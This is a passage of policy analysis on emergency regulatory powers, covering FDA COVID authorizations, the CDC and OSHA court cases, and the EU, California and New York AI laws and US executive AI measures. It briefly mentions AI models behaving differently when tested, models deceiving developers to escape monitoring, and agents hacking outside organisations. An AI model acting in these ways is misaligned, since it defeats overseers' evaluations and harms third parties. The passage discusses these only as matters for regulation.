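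The frequent changes also made requirements hard to predict. By the end of May the FDA had revised one of its application templates six times, and developers who had followed an old version might have to repeat experiments. Of the 237 developers who answered the inspector general's survey, 65% found it at least somewhat challenging to keep up. Among developers who had been through both an emergency authorization and an ordinary FDA clearance, 20 of 22 won authorization for their first COVID-19 test, compared with 64 of 159 newcomers. The survey does not represent all developers, and experienced firms may make better tests. But shifting requirements probably favour companies that already know the regulator, even if nobody intends this.

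The FDA began phasing out unauthorized tests in November 2021. Six months later, GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) found that it was still unclear how the FDA would treat such tests in the next emergency, and recommended that the agency write a policy.

### Hydroxychloroquine

On March 28, 2020, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal body that develops and buys drugs for emergencies, asked the FDA to authorize two closely related malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine. The FDA did so the same day. BARDA and the FDA are part of the same department, and President Trump had repeatedly promoted the drugs.

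The FDA's June 15 letter and memorandum withdrawing the authorization for chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine list the evidence the agency had relied on in March (FDA 2020). Laboratory studies suggested that the drugs acted against the virus at safe doses. A brief report on 100 patients in China described greater improvement than in an unspecified control group. A nonrandomized French study of 20 patients found that the amount of virus fell. The drugs also had long safety records in treating other diseases. The FDA limited their use to hospital patients weighing at least 50 kilograms who could not join a clinical trial.

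The FDA revoked the authorization after 79 days. By then a randomized trial with 150 patients had found that hydroxychloroquine did not clear the virus any better than ordinary care, and a much larger trial had found no benefit in deaths, length of hospital stay or need for a ventilator. Reports of serious heart problems had also continued.

The reason was partly new trials and partly a second look by FDA pharmacologists at the laboratory studies from March. Those studies gave the concentration of the drug in the fluid around infected cells, which a reviewer should compare with the concentration of free drug in a patient's blood plasma. By that comparison, the authorized doses were far too low for an antiviral effect, and a high enough dose would have been too toxic. The pharmacologists filed this review on May 15. Much of the material for it already existed when the FDA granted the request,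 so a few more days of checking in March might have exposed the weakness.

The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020) reports that the decision drew accusations that the FDA had put politics ahead of science. Rick Bright, BARDA's former director, had objected that some imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had never inspected. According to the Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020), Bright was seeking reinstatement after a transfer to another agency, and the FDA said it had tested the imported drugs. The pressure came from the President rather than an industry, so this was not capture in the usual sense, but a loose evidence standard makes it easier for either kind of pressure to influence a decision.

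The FDA revoked its emergency authorization of hydroxychloroquine within three months, despite the President's enthusiasm for the drug. The revocation had a limited effect because doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine, which was already approved for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. The FDA had withdrawn only the permission to treat COVID-19 patients with supplies from the national stockpile.

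### Vaccines and the October standard

The "may be effective" standard applied to vaccines too, and the political pressure was at least as great. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on November 3, 2020. The FDA had said in June that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases. In September it prepared to add that researchers should have followed at least half of a trial's volunteers for two months after their last dose. Trump said on September 23 that the White House might not approve the stricter standard, and called it political. The FDA published it anyway on October 6.

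The requirement for a median of two months of follow-up ruled out authorizing a vaccine before the 2020 election. The main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had begun in late July, with doses three weeks apart, so its volunteers could not reach that median until November. Pfizer announced on November 9 that the vaccine worked and applied for authorization on November 20, once it had the safety data. The FDA's outside advisers debated the evidence in public on December 10 and voted 17 to 4 in favour. The agency authorized the vaccine the next day, and Moderna's a week later.

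The October standard was guidance, so the FDA's commissioner could legally have ignored it. But, as with the exchange-rate promise in Stokey's example, anyone could see whether officials followed it, and an early authorization would have been an obvious departure from it. Nobody had published a comparable test for hydroxychloroquine, so on March 28 the FDA could interpret "may be effective" as it chose.

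The two cases also differed in other ways. The FDA had months to write the vaccine standard, while doctors were already giving hydroxychloroquine to patients when the request arrived. Nine vaccine makers had pledged in September not to apply before they had results from large trials, so Pfizer might have waited even without the standard. The standard probably still mattered, because it gave officials and companies a reason to refuse an early decision without having to argue about the election.

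It may also have caused some delay. Eleven days passed between Pfizer's announcement and its application, while over a thousand Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day. Pfizer would have needed some of that time to prepare the application anyway.

Britain cleared the same vaccine on December 2, nine days before the United States, under a rule that allows the temporary supply of unlicensed medicines. The European Union followed on December 21 with a conditional marketing authorization, a fuller form of approval with more obligations for the manufacturer. Its regulator had planned to decide on December 29 but moved its meeting forward.

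Authorizing the vaccine nine days earlier would have saved lives only to the extent that doses were ready, so estimates of all the lives that vaccines saved are a poor guide to the effect of the delay. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an earlier decision had let three million people at high risk start vaccination nine days sooner. If one in 10,000 of them would otherwise have died on each of those days, and the vaccine prevented 90% of such deaths, the gain would be 3,000,000 × 9 × 0.0001 × 0.9 = 2,430 lives. With only one million doses ready, it would be 810. The nine-day delay was also short compared with the time the emergency power saved, since full US approval of the Pfizer vaccine came on August 23, 2021, more than eight months after the authorization.

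The vaccine authorizations ended on August 27, 2025. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) states that safety concerns were not the reason. The agency cited widespread immunity and the approved vaccines available for people aged 65 or over and for younger people at high risk. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. gave a more political explanation, writing on X that the authorizations had once served to "justify broad mandates" and that the day's actions kept four of his promises, according to RAPS's *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines*. The revocation clause is broad enough to allow either explanation. The October guidance had set out when the authorizations could begin, but no standard published in advance specified when they would end.

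Survey experiments have measured public trust in vaccines authorized for emergency use, not whether the decisions to authorize them were sound. No court struck down the FDA's authorization of the vaccines, but broader pandemic orders from other agencies fared worse in court.

### Evictions and vaccination at work

The CDC ordered a halt to most evictions on September 4, 2020, reasoning that people who lost their homes would crowd together and spread the virus. It relied on a 1944 statute that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. Congress extended the moratorium by one month, and the CDC then renewed it several times on its own authority. The Supreme Court ended it on August 26, 2021, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The Court noted that the moratorium covered at least 80% of the country and between 6 and 17 million tenants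 at risk of eviction, and said it expected Congress to "speak clearly" when granting such power.

The Court had declined to end the moratorium in June, by five votes to four. Justice Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, thought the CDC had exceeded its authority but let the order stand because it was due to expire within weeks. The CDC then issued a new, somewhat narrower order on August 3, which lasted 23 days.

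The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, lost in court faster. Its statute allows it to issue an emergency standard without notice and comment when workers face "grave danger". On November 5, 2021, it used this power to require employers with at least 100 workers to have them vaccinated or tested weekly. An appeals court blocked the rule the next day, and another revived it in December. The Supreme Court blocked it on January 13, 2022, in *NFIB v. OSHA*, 69 days after OSHA issued it and before the testing requirement took effect. The majority held that the statute covered workplace dangers, not public health in general. On the same day, the Court allowed a narrower vaccination rule for staff in health facilities that take federal money.

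Le argues in *Major Questions in Crisis Governance* that the major questions doctrine makes it impossible for agencies to handle emergencies, because Congress cannot describe the right response to an unforeseen crisis in advance. Le proposes that courts also consider whether an emergency measure has democratic backing through the President. The dissenting justices in *NFIB* likewise thought that workplace experts, acting with authorization from Congress and the President, should decide how to protect workers. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three members of the majority, replied that if the constitutional limits applied only in calm times, "declarations of emergencies would never end".

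Emergency use authorization is a good counterexample to the strongest form of Le's claim. Congress wrote that law about 15 years before COVID-19, and it covered the new virus because it specified a kind of decision and a standard of evidence instead of listing diseases. The eviction moratorium failed because the CDC relied on a quarantine law for power over housing. Le has a stronger case on OSHA, which lost in court even though its statute did provide for emergencies. A legislature that wants an emergency power to survive in court apparently has to state how far the power extends as well as when it begins.

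The two cases also show how much the lifespan of an unlawful order can vary. The eviction moratorium ran for almost as long as the 2025 tariffs, while the OSHA rule was blocked before its main burden took effect. Even a ruling after 69 days would come too late to help a company facing a thirty-day hold on an AI model, so the company would need a lower court to step in as quickly as the first one did against OSHA.

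### Where the comparison with AI fails

Vaccine makers could give tens of thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and count how many fell ill. No similar trial can safely test whether an AI model would cause a catastrophe, so testers measure what the model can do and have to guess what people would do with it, or what it would do by itself. Regulators could correct the hydroxychloroquine decision within 79 days because hospitals were already running trials that counted deaths. If regulators mistakenly allowed a dangerous AI model, they might not get comparable evidence until it caused a disaster.

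Antibody tests are the closest match to AI models, because the National Cancer Institute could compare a product's results with samples whose status it knew, much as testers can give a model problems whose answers they know. But an AI model, unlike a blood test, may behave differently because it is being tested.

The FDA was also deciding about products meant to fight the threat. People died while they waited for it to authorize tests and vaccines, so it made sense to accept weaker evidence in an emergency. An AI model under review may itself be the threat. The equivalent of the FDA's "may be effective" standard would be a rule that lets officials restrict a model on weaker evidence that it may be dangerous. Officials who made a mistake under that rule would restrict a safe model rather than authorize a useless drug. The success of the vaccine authorizations is therefore evidence that officials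 can judge quickly with good data, but not that relaxing safety checks works for AI.

Drug companies also had more incentive to cooperate with regulators than AI companies do. Unapproved medicines are banned by default, so a company that wanted to sell one had to bring its data to the FDA, which could refuse by doing nothing. US law has no general ban on releasing unapproved AI models, so an official who wants to stop a release has to act first, possibly with little data and against a company that has strong reasons to resist. The FDA can decide within hours once an emergency begins because it reviews data beforehand. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would need another way to get the data from companies.

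## The record of enacted AI laws

The European Union (EU), California and New York have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. All three laws require companies to assess dangers and report them, but only the EU law also lets an authority take a model off the market.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft classified AI systems by their use, banning a few uses and putting strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or controlling a power grid. A model that can draft a contract, write computer code and explain a laboratory technique has no single use, so the draft barely covered it.

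OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the bill. Governments had already begun to discuss general-purpose AI, but ChatGPT made the gap much harder to ignore. In June 2023 the Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models to its version, and negotiators agreed on a final text that December. That text has separate rules for these models and extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of such risk.

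The original drafters of the EU bill failed to foresee the most important development in their field less than two years ahead. Lawmakers could correct the mistake in the bill itself because it had not yet passed. If it had passed in early 2022, the EU would probably have needed a second law.

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, according to Cooley, but its duties began in stages. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) dates the bans to February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models to August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2, 2026. In the year before enforcement began, companies had to comply and officials held technical talks with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Enforcement began more than five years after the proposal, and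 three years and eight months after ChatGPT appeared.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not.

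The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to reduce a risk. In the most extreme case, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The office still moved fairly quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement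 test over lab incidents* (2026). Fines in the first months would have been surprising, since, as Christoph notes, the EU's law on large online platforms led to several early investigations but no fines in its first year.

### The postponement of 2026

The duties for high-risk uses were also due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The final text was published on July 24, 2026, nine days before the deadline, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The National Law Review reports that this text moved the duties for stand-alone systems to December 2, 2027. Leaseurope gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for AI built into products such as medical devices.

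This weakens the claim that statutes are predictable. A company that read the Act in 2024 had two years' notice of its deadline, but from November 2025 it could not be sure that the deadline would hold. Companies that spent money to meet the deadline did worse than those that bet on a delay. Kydland and Prescott's argument about discretion applies here too, because a legislature, like an official, can change its mind. If companies expect a postponement, they prepare less, which then becomes a reason to postpone.

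However, the dates for general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk, did not move. The proposed delay was also public eight months before it became law, whereas the 2025 tariff rates changed twice in about a week. The Commission wanted to tie the new high-risk dates to when the standards were ready, but lawmakers set fixed dates instead. The Act was still far more predictable than the tariff orders, though less predictable than its original timetable suggested.

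### California and New York

California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

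A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects model weights and decides whether to release a model. With each new model it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

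SB 53 doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet. A company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so the framework works like a rule the company has written for itself. This gives companies some reason to promise little, because a vague promise is harder to break. A company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

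New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited deploying any frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state's attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed on changes with the legislature, which she signed on March 27, 2026. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), dropped the prohibition and the injunctions and copied most of its definitions and duties from SB 53.

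| | EU AI Act (most advanced models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| What large developers publish | Summary of training content | Safety framework; risk summary for each model | Same as California |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
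| Deadline for reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Power to stop a model | From August 2026 | None | None |

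State penalties are small for large AI companies. A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe up to $300 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million for a violation in California.

Both state laws also leave out many near misses. The theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The first version of the RAISE Act covered any theft of weights that gave evidence of increased risk. This cut may be the most harmful, because near misses are so informative.

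It is too early to judge how well the reporting works. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will not publish anonymized summaries until January 2027. Nobody has yet had to comply with the New York law. Neither law is certain to last, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome and has called on Congress to override such laws. DWT thinks these two laws could be prime targets.

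### Computing thresholds and how they age

All three laws cover models based partly on how much computation was used to train them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains the appeal of this measure. For several years, developers could predict fairly well how much more capable a model would become with more training data and computation. Large training runs also need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so regulators can find out who is conducting them. A threshold spares small companies and saves officials from testing every model.

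By a common estimate, pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens of data, about what Caputo reports for leading models at the time, would need 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations. That is nine times the EU threshold but slightly below the one in California and New York.

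Companies have since found other ways to make models more capable. Caputo wrote in early 2025, when the gains from larger pretraining runs seemed to be shrinking and companies were turning to "reasoning" models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so they use more computation per question. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones.

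The state laws count reinforcement learning and other later training towards the threshold. Another 2 × 10^25 operations of such training would bring the invented model's total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the laws would apply. But they don't count the computation a model uses to answer questions. Caputo thinks the EU's wording, which refers to the computation used for training, would also need a very generous reading to include it. A model could therefore become more dangerous while staying below the threshold, because its users let it work for longer.

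Distillation is another way around the threshold. By training a small model on a large one's answers, a developer can transfer much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. The first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, but the final version has no such clause.

The thresholds probably still cover the leading companies' best models. Later models are harder to cover, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. A model as dangerous as today's strongest could eventually take fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

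The EU can respond to such changes without a new law. The Commission can amend the threshold unless the Parliament or the member states object, and it can decide that a particular model below the threshold poses a systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology may only recommend new definitions to the legislature, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the threshold every year. New York's new office can write rules and add reporting requirements, but the 10^26 threshold is in the statute, which an agency normally cannot override.

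In the earlier worked example, this kind of ageing could keep a new rule from ever making up for its late start. A power to update the threshold would slow the ageing but make the law somewhat less predictable, since a developer might learn during training that its model was covered after all.

### Lobbying on the record

*Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default. It cited documents that the European Commission had released under freedom of information rules. The final Act does not treat these systems as high-risk by default, although this alone does not prove that OpenAI's arguments were the reason.

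Opposition from governments came later. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for general-purpose models. Mistral, a French AI company, had lobbied for lighter treatment with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it. The three governments may have wanted to defend a national industry even without the lobbying. The Act kept binding rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties but not those for general-purpose models.

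*SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the amendments lawmakers made to the bill "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

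The committee's list is better evidence of influence than most statistical studies of rulemaking offer, because it gives both the changes and the reason for them, though it does not show which group asked for which change. Not every change is consistent with capture by the largest companies. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, for instance, helped smaller developers but not the leading ones. Removing the audits and lowering the penalty did benefit the leading companies, and it is hard to see how either made the public safer.

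Anyone can compare the two versions of New York's RAISE Act line by line. But Governor Hochul and the legislature agreed on the rewrite after lawmakers had voted, and the concern about specificity in the memorandum does not explain why the penalties had to fall by 90%.

### Whether any law could have stopped Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Suppose the company had planned an ordinary release instead.

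The EU's AI Office could not have prevented it, or even insisted on seeing Anthropic's Mythos model, because its powers would not begin for almost four months. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesman said the EU would make sure it received access, "if needed", once enforcement began in August. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that officials were still preparing to ask for access in late May. Anthropic did offer access to the EU's cybersecurity agency before the powers began, according to Agence Europe. Even with its current powers, the office could only keep the model off the European market, and criminals elsewhere could still use it to attack European hospitals.

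SB 53 was in force in California, but it gave nobody the power to block a model's release. The attorney general could have sued for up to $1 million if Anthropic had broken its own framework or failed to publish the required documents. A general California law also allows injunctions against unlawful business practices, but a company that published honest reports and kept to its framework would have complied with SB 53, however dangerous its model was.

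New York's final law was nine months from taking effect. It bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement, but the statement mainly covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The two abandoned versions would have done more. The original RAISE Act was to take effect ninety days after becoming law, so it would have been in force by the end of March 2026 if Hochul and the legislature had not changed it. New York's attorney general could then have asked a court to block a release that created an unreasonable risk. SB 1047 would have allowed a similar request in California.

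Either case would have been difficult. A judge would have had to interpret "unreasonable risk", a standard in Kaplow's sense, for the first time and within days, and Anthropic held most of the evidence. Because Anthropic restricted Mythos voluntarily, an attorney general would probably have had no reason to sue. If a less cautious company had built the model, none of the three enacted laws would have let an authority stop its release that April.

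## Executive AI policy from 2023 to June 2026

Between 2023 and June 2026, two US presidents acted on AI without waiting for Congress, using executive orders, export rules, demands on individual companies and, in one case, a blacklisting. The table lists the main measures, with an Italian order for comparison. Few had a single obvious trigger, so the third column counts the time from the event that officials most plausibly had in mind.

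| Measure | Issued | Trigger to effect | Legal basis | Reversal | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ban on selling chips like Nvidia's H200 to China | October 7, 2022 | No single trigger | Export Control Reform Act | December 8, 2025: President's announcement, then a rule | 3 years 2 months |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | March 30, 2023 | 10 days from a data leak | EU privacy law | April 28, 2023: company met conditions | 29 days |
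| Executive Order 14110 | October 30, 2023 | 14 months from ChatGPT's release to first reports due | Defense Production Act, for the reporting duty | January 20, 2025: new executive order | 448 days |
| Rule to make that reporting permanent | September 11, 2024 (proposal) | Never took effect | Defense Production Act | Unfinished when Trump revoked the order | No time in force |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 15, 2025 | Compliance due after 120 days | Export Control Reform Act | May 13, 2025: announcement and instruction not to enforce | 118 days |
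| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | April 9, 2025 | Immediate | Export Control Reform Act | July 14, 2025: promise of licences | 96 days |
| Designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk | February 27, 2026 | 3 days from an ultimatum | Two procurement statutes | One court blocked part of it on March 26, 2026; another upheld the rest | Partly in force |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2, 2026 | 56 days from the Mythos announcement | President's general authority | None | In force |

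### Measures that officials soon undid

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its strictest provision required the Commerce Department to collect reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California and New York later adopted. Developers had to describe their training runs, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests.

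Any later president could revoke the order unilaterally, so the department set out to put the reporting duty into a rule. In September 2024, 317 days after the order was signed, it published a proposal that called for quarterly reports. The comment period lasted only 30 days, but President Trump revoked the order 131 days after the proposal, on his first day back in office. (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* attributes the revocation to an order that Trump signed three days later, but that order dealt with what agencies had already done under Biden's.) Biden's order was in force for 448 days, and the Cato Institute puts the median rulemaking at 401 days, so to finish in time the department would have had to start almost at once and meet no serious trouble.

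Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule five days before he left office. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it would have imposed the first export controls on model weights and a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes it as an interim final rule and notes that the weight controls covered only certain closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

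Accounts differ on when the AI Diffusion Rule ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives May 13, two days before companies had to comply. The department left the formal repeal for later, and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that it also issued a revised press release on May 16. The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

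An under secretary at the department told enforcement staff to ignore the rule, which immediately had the same effect as repeal, without waiting for a new rulemaking. Being a regulation gave the rule little protection, because hardly any company would sue to restore limits on its own sales. A rule requiring safety tests would be just as exposed if only the companies it burdened could sue to have it enforced.

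A change of president explains the end of Biden's order and the Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration also changed its own policy on Nvidia's H20 chip within months. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within earlier limits on exports to China. In April 2025 the administration told the company that it now needed a licence to sell the chip there, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and the company then announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

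That December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, and the Commerce Department changed its rules to match in January 2026. Officials who favoured the sales argued that selling the chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Critics replied that the chips would help China's military and its AI companies catch up. It is hard to say whether the sales raise catastrophic risk, but a licence granted for a share of the revenue looks more like a bargain than a judgement about security. Published rules do sometimes last, since the near-ban on chips of this class had survived one change of president and lasted far longer than anything else in the table.

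### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, seven months before Biden signed his order, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Ten days earlier, a software fault had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and had exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, an EU privacy law that had applied since 2018. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, did not inform the people concerned and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then cut off access to ChatGPT from Italy.

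On April 11 the Garante gave OpenAI a list of requirements, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a notice about its use of data, let people object to that use, give them a way to have false information corrected or erased, and ask users to confirm their age. It had until September to add a fuller system of age checks. OpenAI made the first set of changes, and the service returned on April 28.

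The Garante used discretion in choosing its target and timing, but a statute had already given it the power to suspend data processing and set out the duties that the Garante accused OpenAI of breaking. The statute's drafters did not have to foresee chatbots for it to cover them. OpenAI also knew after twelve days how to get the block lifted, whereas the US government never published any conditions for lifting the H20 restriction.

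Meeting the Garante's conditions mostly meant adding notices and forms, whereas a company may be unable to remove a dangerous capability from a model in a month, or at all. The block was also easy to evade. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading censorship rose. Evasion limited the disruption, but a block that people can evade so easily would do little to stop someone who wanted to misuse a dangerous model.

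### The supply chain designation

In February 2026 the Defense Department used a power meant for saboteurs against Anthropic, an American AI company. Military and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Defense Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth required a similar clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

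This chronology comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The four-page memorandum explaining the decision is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day.

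The government argues that a military cannot rely on a supplier that claims a say in how it fights. In the memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. He later added that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time for any exception to its two restrictions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the argument without suggesting sabotage. It accepts that a company is free to criticize the government and to decline its business, but argues that a company that keeps control over lawful military uses of a vital product leaves commanders uncertain whether the product will work when they need it.

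Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its opinions, had misused a security law and had skipped the normal process for cancelling contracts. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has deployed it. Anthropic had also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Because the department relied on two statutes, two courts heard the dispute, and they disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech, were imposed without a prior hearing, and had no basis in a statute that defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The department's own conduct counted heavily against it. A day after the formal determination, Michael wrote to Anthropic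 that "we are very close here" on the contract, and by April agencies were working with the company on Mythos. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Lin set aside the designation under that statute, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and other agencies' steps to carry out Trump's order.

The federal appeals court in Washington considered the parallel designation under a 2018 supply chain security law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judges' interference with military supplies during a war. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the court upheld the designation 2–1 on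 September 25. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Both rulings stand for now. Other agencies and private contractors may deal with Anthropic again, but the department can still exclude it from procurements that the 2018 law covers. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Writing in late November, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The government's appeal against Lin's rulings was still pending in October.

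The first court order came 27 days after the announcement, and Lin delayed its effect by another week. A court rarely moves that fast, but a thirty-day hold on a model would have expired before the order took effect. The designation also left companies less sure which conduct could get them designated. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes the ruling for widening the conduct that counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA is a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but its reading is plausible because the majority accepted openly stated contract terms as part of the evidence.

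Hegseth's designation of Anthropic was not intended to reduce catastrophic risk, but it shows that a power to act quickly against a single company can also be used against one that refuses to drop limits it considers necessary for safety. If the Washington ruling stands, developers will have a reason to place fewer such limits on military use or to withhold information about their models' weaknesses.

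### How Executive Order 14409 came about

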